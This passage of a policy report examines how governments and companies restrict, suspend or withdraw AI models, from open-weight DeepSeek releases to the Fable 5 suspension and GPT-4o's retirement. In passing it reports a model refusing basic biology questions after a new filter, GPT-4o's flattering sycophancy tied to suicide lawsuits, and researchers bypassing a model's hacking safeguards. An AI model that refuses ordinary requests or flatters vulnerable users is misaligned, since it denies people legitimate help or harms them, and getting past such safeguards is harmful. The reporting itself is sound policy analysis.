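### Why people defend open weights

Defenders of open models first point to what the public would lose. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the chairmen say much the same about prices, so the point about costs is hard to dispute.

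A company with its own copy of a model can also keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes its terms. Open weights therefore only partly meet Collingridge's preference for technologies that people can correct, because each user can change the model or easily stop using it, but society as a whole cannot withdraw it. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly, which few companies allow with a hosted model.

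Defenders of open models want critics to show how much harm released weights add, since people could write spam and look up dangerous information before they had language models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence of added danger to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor open models instead.

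The evidence has changed since then, at least for hacking. According to *Beijing's AI Playbook*, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. People with a few thousand dollars of computing can also remove such a model's safeguards. The committees describe one possible result from September and October, when several South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, though nobody has shown that the attacks would have failed without it.

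American politicians do not consistently oppose open weights. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An American substitute would reduce dependence on China and the risk of code with hidden weaknesses, but it would not stop the hackers, who could download the American model too.

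### What governments can still restrict

Even without a recall, a government can limit who uses a model and for what. It has the most control over its own computers. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order rests on a 2018 supply-chain law, covers other companies' products if they are built on DeepSeek's technology, and lets agencies ask for exceptions. The order excludes national security systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

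The department issued this order on 24 July but made it public only in October, and it drew little public opposition. Few people outside an agency lose anything when it changes its software, just as few people minded when Congress took TikTok off federal devices. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, wants to go further. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban federal systems from using any AI model from a country that the United States treats as a foreign adversary, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

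Such orders also affect contractors. According to Inside Government Contracts, the first public order under the 2018 law, issued in September 2025, stopped contractors with new or modified contracts from supplying products made by the software company Acronis to the agencies concerned. Some American states had acted earlier. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes an executive order that kept DeepSeek off state devices and state wireless networks, including for contractors. Procurement rules can also influence companies they do not cover, because a supplier with both public and private customers may drop a forbidden model altogether to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions of its product.

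Outside government, the options differ a good deal in how much they leave untouched:

| What a government can restrict | Who carries it out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use by public bodies and their contractors | Agencies and suppliers | Everyone else |
| The developer's own app | App stores, network operators, the developer | Copies on other people's computers |
| Downloads | Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Existing copies, BitTorrent and foreign sites |
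| Large-scale running of the model | Cloud companies and sellers of chips | Small models, and chips people already own |
| Later versions | The developer | Every version already public |

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data and, dissatisfied with the answer, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. An Italian company could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it in Milan without sending data to China, so restricting the service but not the weights made sense if the concern was privacy.

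Removing a model from the main hosting site would stop many casual users, who would not bother to look elsewhere. The British experiments with blocking pirate sites suggest that restricting access works better when several sites disappear at once. The effect may be weaker for models, because someone who wants a particular model needs to find it only once, while people who pirate films have to return for each new one.

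Control over chips is more useful for the largest models. R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 671 gigabytes, and it takes at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces that to five chips, at some loss of quality. Most people who want to run a model of this size will therefore rent the hardware, and a government could require cloud companies to refuse certain models. The companies would have to inspect what their customers run, which many customers would resent. Such a rule would not affect people who run models small enough for a laptop.

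A government can also stop its own developers from publishing their next models. China, which has the most influence over the developers in question, may do so. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. With the exemption, China seems to admit that it cannot recall what its companies have released, though it might have exempted this technology anyway because it wants Chinese models to spread abroad.

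### Do old weights become harmless?

Better models appear every few months, and most companies switch to them voluntarily. A government mainly worried about dependence can therefore restrict later versions and expect the old ones to lose most of their commercial users within a few years. This approach would not work if an old model remained good enough and cost almost nothing to keep running, which may be true of a model that summarises support calls.

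The risk of misuse depends less on a model's age than on what it can do and how well people can defend themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released model scores 60 on a scale of hacking ability. Defenders can stop attacks up to level 50 today, and newer models help them improve by 10 a year. After a year, the old model no longer threatens well-defended targets, though it still threatens a hospital that has not updated its software. Now suppose another harm requires a score of only 55 and nobody finds a defence against it. The old model is then as dangerous in ten years as it is today, even if newer models score 90.

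Fake sexual images of real people belong to the second kind. Image generators could already make them in 2022, and releasing a better generator doesn't protect people from images made with an old one. Help with biological weapons might also belong to the second kind if an open model ever gave enough of it, although companies that synthesise DNA could still screen their orders. Hacking is closer to the first kind. The five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model were useful to the extent that defenders spent them finding and fixing flaws in their software.

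Some released weights may become more dangerous over time. As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run a model that once needed nine expensive chips. Programmers also write better tools for it, such as software that lets it work through a long task by itself. Tests at release can therefore underestimate what someone can do with the same weights several years later.

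## Can a government switch off a hosted AI model?

When a company withdraws a hosted model, its users have no copy to fall back on, unlike DeepSeek's weights, which people have downloaded and nobody can recall. The model stops responding, and so does any software that relies on it. Since 2023, regulators in Italy, the United States and China have each led companies to withdraw a popular AI product or part of one. The companies acted within about a day of the order or by the date the rule took effect. It is harder to tell from these cases what happens when people lose a product they have depended on for years.

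### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and that the company didn't check whether users were children. By the next day OpenAI was blocking visitors from Italy. European data protection law already gave the authority this power, so it didn't need a vote in parliament or a judge's approval.

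In April the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give a valid legal basis for training on it, let people object to that use, and ask users their age. The company restored the service on 28 April. By then it had published more about its use of data, given Europeans a form for objecting, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. These changes applied to what OpenAI did from then on, and the models it had already trained went back into service. The restriction therefore had little lasting effect for people who minded how the company had already used their data.

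Within three weeks of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian programmers' output had fallen by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure counts only releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 24 in 1,000 released something on an average day, and the block reduced that by about 12. The paper's broader measures of output showed no clear change.

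The same researchers replaced that paper a year later. In the new version, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over four working days before the ban and four after it:

| Group | Effect of the ban |
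|---|---|
| All Italian users | No significant change in the amount or quality of output, but they resolved fewer reported bugs and other tasks |
| Less experienced users (accounts opened in 2017 or later) | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, then a smaller effect |
| Experienced users | Little change overall, but about a fifth less likely to produce something when compared with other Europeans on the same project |

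The gain for beginners who lost access to ChatGPT may have come from avoiding its mistakes. In 2023 it often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and beginners were less able to spot them. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

Some Italians tried to get round the block. Searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the block, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

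Kreitmeir and Raschky warn governments to consider the economic cost of such bans, but their results suggest this one did programmers little harm. ChatGPT was four months old, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. A similar block today would affect companies that have since built OpenAI's models into their daily work, and a study of four days in 2023 can't show how those companies would manage.

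### The suspension of Fable 5

The United States acted even faster against a newer product. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available. It offered the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners who used it to defend against cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive based on export controls, which limit the technology foreigners may obtain. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers that evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,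 Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considered the finding minor because, in its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and said the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

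Most of the public evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. If the company is right, the suspension prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Its argument about the number of users is weaker. Hundreds of millions of people cannot have come to depend on a model within three days, so the figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it. If the flaw is serious, wide access also strengthens the case for acting quickly, because more people could exploit it.

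Older Claude models stayed available throughout, which kept the disruption small. Someone who had moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on 9 June could move back. Some businesses had a harder time because their software automatically adopts the newest model and they may not have known they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every connection to Fable 5, including those inside tools bought from other companies, and to check whether their contracts and internal rules allowed a different model.

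Negotiations took less than three weeks. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards for testing before release.

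Under this agreement, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more of users' harmless coding requests than before. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users found the model worse after its return and complained that it refused basic biology questions. Others were annoyed about its price, which had little to do with the government.

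The suspension was a bargaining tactic, much as Italy's block of ChatGPT and Brazil's block of X were. A company whose product is offline loses revenue and customers every day, while users can put up with an outage they expect to end. Hosted models suit this pressure because the company can restore them as quickly as it withdrew them. The pressure would be much weaker if the company didn't want to return to the market or couldn't fix the fault.

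### Why Americans lost access too

The directive applied only to foreign nationals and did not order a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company that has only email addresses and payment details can't easily tell a French engineer in Texas from her American colleague. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that all customers share the service the models run on, which made it impractical to exclude only some of them.

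A government that restricts a product for only some users should expect the company to exclude too many people or too few, depending on which mistake would hurt the company more. Anthropic risked breaking export law with every foreigner it missed, so it erred toward excluding too many. Australian social media platforms lose a user whenever they identify a child, and they left most children on. Companies could avoid both mistakes by checking everyone's identity in advance, but then all users would have to hand over personal documents, even though the restriction doesn't affect the great majority of them.

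The order also reminded foreign customers that Washington can cut them off. A Frankfurt bank that runs its software on Claude has no vote in American elections, and its own government cannot order Anthropic to restore the service. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that countries in this position will develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Frequent use of this power could gradually weaken it, because some countries may choose open-weight models, which no government could then switch off.

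### China's rule on AI companions

In July 2026, many Chinese users lost AI characters that they had had years to become attached to. These characters play romantic partners, friends, figures from games or dead relatives. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other departments had issued rules in April that took effect on 15 July. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), the rules ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships".

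Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, describes more of the text:

- A service may no longer aim to replace social interaction.
- It must warn users against relying on it too much.
- It must not manipulate their feelings in ways that lead them to make poor decisions.
- It must not encourage extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors.

As described, the rules would still let a company offer an AI companion that discouraged heavy use, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew theirs. As with Fable 5, the companies went further than the wording required, perhaps because nobody could predict how much attachment the regulator would tolerate.

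Alibaba deleted the companion feature from its Qwen app on the day the rules took effect. ByteDance ended the companion feature in its Doubao chatbot the same day, but gave users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, its app for AI characters and stories.

The number of people affected is uncertain. Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024, though some people had made several. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, according to Sixth Tone, but nobody has published a newer count of the characters. Most of those 382 million probably lost nothing they cared about, since they kept the chatbot. The loss was severe for a minority. A 24-year-old student in Kunming used to talk to her character for more than five hours a day, and said it had pulled her out of self-doubt.

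Users deleted the apps in protest and urged one another to telephone the companies. Some joined groups to defend their rights. Others moved to Maoxiang, uploaded old conversations to different chatbots, or paid for a new character on another platform. Some of them were disappointed because the new character did not behave like the old one. A companion is harder to replace than most products because its value comes partly from what one particular character seems to remember about its user, which a competitor can't easily reproduce.

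Dependence is hard to count against the restriction here, because it is also the harm that the rules were meant to reduce. One woman exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She told Sixth Tone that the conversations had become an addiction and made it harder to get over him, yet she would willingly pay to have the feature back. An economist who asked what she would pay would record a large loss, but a doctor might see the same change as an improvement.

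Nobody has yet shown which is more common. Researchers could compare Doubao's users, who had three months to adjust, with Qwen's, who had none, but the companies hold the data. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, opposes outright bans and wants platforms to help users mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. Her proposal would make the loss easier to bear, but moving a character may also preserve the attachment the regulator objects to.

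The case is good evidence that a government can take away something people love. The feature was at least two years old, and the protests did not bring it back. But users could not vote the Chinese government out. An elected government might have delayed the rules after the first angry calls.

The rules are easier to enforce against companies than against people at home. Alibaba withdrew companions from its app, but it has published the weights of many Qwen models. Anyone with a suitable computer can download one and instruct it to play the boyfriend they lost, without any company's permission. Few of the people who grieved for their companions are likely to have the skill or hardware to do this, so the withdrawal probably still reduced use a good deal.

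### Florida's request and narrower state rules

American states have mostly tried to change chatbots rather than remove them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. OpenAI and Altman are contesting the lawsuit.

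In September, a federal judge returned the suit against OpenAI and Altman to Florida state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. He argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

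*How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. He also wants the company to keep minors off ChatGPT and limit the chatbot's human-like features. Adults could go on using the current version, so the restriction on new models resembles New York's freeze on ride-hailing licences. Some headlines made the request sound broader, like a ban on ChatGPT or on all new models.

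The request appears to be undecided. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists it as under deliberation and records no step after the motion of 28 September. In August 2025, a federal judge denied Uthmeier's similar request to make the messaging app Snapchat exclude children, because the Florida law behind it was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). The Snapchat decision doesn't settle the suit against OpenAI, which relies on consumer protection law and is before a state court.

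Even a victory might affect only Florida. OpenAI could change ChatGPT nationwide, offer a different version in the state, or withdraw some services there. The request to control how OpenAI, a Californian company, develops models for the whole world looks the hardest to win, and OpenAI would probably appeal if a state court granted it.

Narrower restrictions have had more success:

| Place | Restriction | What people keep |
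|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | AI tools may not create fake nude images of real people | Other image tools |
| Illinois | AI may not provide therapy on its own or make therapeutic decisions | Limited use by therapists, for example for administration |
| Nevada | AI may not pose as a mental-health professional or offer professional care | General conversation |
| California | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must alert parents if a child turns off safety settings | The chatbot |
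| New York City schools | Pupils may not use certain AI tools, and some use in high schools is limited | Use outside school |

Minnesota legislators passed a ban on AI nudification in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A judge twice refused to suspend it, first temporarily and then for the duration of the case. In the ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge counted xAI's delay against it, reasoning that the company would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm.

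The vote was so one-sided partly because hardly anyone will publicly defend making fake nude pictures of a classmate, and because most users of an image generator lose nothing when it blocks such pictures. The law can't remove image generators that people already run on their own computers, but it can make this feature much harder to find for anyone who relies on a popular hosted service.

None of the state rules in the table sets a minimum age for using a chatbot, though Florida's injunction would in effect set one for ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a separate, more restricted version for minors. This may be easier to enforce than excluding minors, because a teenager who gives a true age still gets a chatbot and so has less reason to lie, and OpenAI doesn't lose a user. But it leaves decisions about what is safe for teenagers largely to OpenAI, which is what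 Uthmeier objects to.

### How long users need to switch

These withdrawals differ most in how much time people had had to become dependent and in what they could use instead.

| Product withdrawn | Time in use before the withdrawal | What users still had | Time offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 months | GitHub Copilot and other tools | 4 weeks |
| Fable 5 | 3 days | Older Claude models and competitors | Less than 3 weeks |
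| Companions on Doubao | At least 2 years | Doubao itself and other character apps | Not restored |

None of these cases involved a business that had relied on a model for years and then lost every version of it at once. The Fable 5 suspension shows that a government can have a frontier system switched off within hours, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of long dependence, because any company that had used Claude before June still had the model it had been using.

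The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes closer to a government switching off a hosted model. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a version of Claude without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that were already using them, such as Defense, six months to do so. Six months is also DoorDash's longest estimate for replacing a Chinese model.

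Lawsuits followed, so the Pentagon's case does not show how long the change takes. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's in September. The six-month transition period was also a political choice and may have been longer or shorter than the engineers needed. Still, the government strongly wanted to drop the supplier and thought its own departments needed a transition period.

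A regulator can avoid most of the disruption of a shutdown when only the newest model is dangerous, because customers can return to the previous one. This is much harder if the fault affects all of a company's models, or if officials discover it only after customers have moved on and the company has retired the older versions. The company could still switch everything off the same evening, but an insurer might then need months to resume processing claims, and a hospital would have to work without its software until it found a replacement. Officials would have to weigh that disruption against the danger of leaving the models running while customers switched. No government has yet faced that choice with a widely used AI model.

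## Do attached users make AI companies retreat?

Companies also withdraw models without a government order. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it within days because users protested, many of whom thought of the model as a friend. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026 and did not restore it. If users' attachment could make OpenAI reverse a change to its own product, a regulator who wanted the same change might face at least as much resistance.

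### GPT-4o, removed twice

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. People liked its warm, chatty style, but it also tended to agree with them. In April 2025 an update made it so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update within days.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), each account lost GPT-4o as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. Businesses whose software used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API could keep using it.

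A Reddit post that accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Other users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported. Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He said that if OpenAI ever withdrew it, users would get "plenty of notice".

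This was only a partial retreat. Free users, the great majority, never got GPT-4o back, and GPT-5 remained the default for paying users. In September users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched to a different model when a conversation became emotional, even if they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI defended the switching as a safety measure and kept it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

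On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Several things had changed since August:

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Use of GPT-4o | Default model for most users | Chosen by 0.1% of users each day |
| Replacement | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI over suicide or delusions | None | At least 12 |
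| Response to protests | Restored for paying users within days | Retirement went ahead |

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed the first of these lawsuits on 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's return, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven more, which accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A California court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), though other reports say 13. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen cases by July and said the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

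OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it and newer models had improved, and did not mention the lawsuits. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. Both reasons may be true. Altman had promised in October to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, and the company broke that promise within four months.

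The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that it meant about 100,000 people, while The Decoder said it could be several hundred thousand. A petition also pointed out that free users couldn't select the model. If only one user in twenty had the option, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. That is still a small minority, but the percentage doesn't measure how much each person OpenAI upsets will lose.

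So much changed between August and February that nobody can say which change made OpenAI hold firm, but it probably wasn't the volume of protest. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counted posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that they peaked around the February retirement. The count understates the August protest, because the hashtag was new and much of the anger was on Reddit, but users had clearly not stopped complaining when OpenAI went ahead in February. By then, OpenAI had far fewer customers to lose and more lawsuits to fear if it kept the model.

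OpenAI had in effect phased GPT-4o out. It took the model away from free users, made paying users select it deliberately, and offered them replacements that most came to use. The American limits on leaded petrol worked similarly, since the market shrank as drivers replaced old cars. The phase-out made the final step easier, but it also meant that OpenAI spent another six months offering a model that officials reportedly considered hard to make safe.

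### What the replacements lacked

GPT-4o's supporters said its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models. They ran 14 conversations five times per model, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Software that uses a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

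| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models detected crises more reliably but were more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

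These scores don't prove that users imagined the difference. A language model may give a top score to a stock sympathetic phrase that a lonely person finds cold, and the researchers used their own company's scoring software. They also didn't test GPT-5.2, the replacement OpenAI offered in February. But if the results are roughly right, part of what users missed was familiarity, which a new model can't have on its first day. Companies would then face some protest over any replacement, however good, and could reduce that protest by letting people use both models for a while.

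### What people wrote

Three studies examined the protests through social media posts. They cover only people who posted, so they cannot measure how common resistance was among GPT-4o's users.

For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the August removal, over 90% of them from X. Naito and a language model independently sorted them by topic. Emotional attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but the search may have found different communities in the two languages.

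Naito concludes that attachment narrows the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model, and suggests measuring it before and during deployment so they can act in time. This is the power problem in Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes entrenched, with users' attachment rather than infrastructure as the cause. Two days of posts can't test the claim, because they show that people were upset but not whether OpenAI had lost the ability to act. The February retirement counts against the strong version, that attachment prevents companies from acting, since OpenAI removed the model after another six months in which paying users could have grown more attached. A weaker version, that attachment can delay a change, is still plausible because the August protest did delay the removal.

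Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories. One person who used the model as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shifted the percentages considerably.

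Lai also looked at how people described losing their choice of model. About half of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" (16 of 31) also mentioned users' rights or their say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the others. Lai reads this as a sign that coercion turned private disappointment into collective protest. Another possible explanation is that people who like the language of rights also tend to use words such as "forced". Loss aversion would lead to anger under either explanation, and two weeks' notice in February did not prevent that anger.

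Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu classified them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2% were mainly about alternatives. That suggests the most committed users were not looking for a substitute, though people who had found one had less reason to keep posting under that hashtag.

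Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, one human coder has checked only the classification of reasons, in 200 posts. Agreement on individual reasons was moderate to good.

### A campaign that asks for less and less

Users kept campaigning for GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, but the company has not brought it back. On 28 February about 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with hundreds of paper cranes. Campaigners at first wanted the model back in ChatGPT. Later some asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. By 11 October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, as 量子位 reported, and OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' latest demands.

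Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running GPT-4o, but nobody could then withdraw the model. A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group argues that publication would be safe because OpenAI's own 2024 assessment rated the model's risks in hacking, biology and autonomy as low. Those ratings don't cover emotional dependence or encouragement of delusions, the harms alleged in the lawsuits. If those allegations are even partly right, the model may harm some of the people who most want a permanent copy.

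Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users with technical skills partly got around the retirement by building their own versions through the API, where GPT-4o remained available. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest API version in October but leave others running. The February decision therefore removed GPT-4o only from the place where most people used it.

### Replika and Character.AI

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets people create an AI companion. In February 2023 Luka stopped the companions from doing erotic role-play. That month Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Lai cites research in which users described Luka's change as their companion's death. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard study in which about 37% of users called their Replika a partner, which helps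 to explain the reaction.

Luka partly gave way in March, letting only people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. New York's freeze on ride-hailing licences had similarly spared existing drivers. Such a compromise gives the people most likely to protest no reason to do so, and the restriction covers a larger share of users as new ones arrive. But it doesn't protect existing users whom the feature may be harming.

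Luka had a lot of money at stake. That March, Reuters reported that Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers, and a romantic relationship was one of the things they paid for. The effect of the February change on revenue is unclear. Many subscribers paid for a year at a time, so most of them had not yet had to decide whether to renew when Luka reversed part of the change.

In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to characters that they or other people invented, announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, and gradually less. They kept other functions, such as making videos and interactive stories. Families had been suing the company since 2024, and a judge had rejected its argument that the First Amendment protected a chatbot's output.

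Many teenagers complained, but the company went ahead. It said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, though some children will have given a false age. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected some minors to leave. It is not publicly known how many did or how much revenue the company lost as a result.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, less than a year after the restriction took effect. The timing alone does not show that the restriction caused it. The company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and chatbots are expensive to run. Blaming the restriction would require evidence that revenue fell when minors lost access to the chat, and fell by more than expected from a group that probably paid little.

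The companies' interests explain these decisions better than the strength of users' feelings does. Luka restored much of what it had taken away from its paying customers. Character.AI and OpenAI did not retreat, but Character.AI's restriction applied to a minority of users who brought it legal trouble, and OpenAI's final retirement of GPT-4o affected few people. The Chinese companies that withdrew AI companions in July 2026 did not retreat either, but they had rules to obey.

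Attached users are a stronger obstacle to a company restricting its own product than to a government restricting every company's. If Luka alone bans erotic role-play, its customers can move to a competitor that still offers it. They have fewer places to go if a regulator bans it for every app, so Luka loses less by complying.

### Do users want AI left alone?

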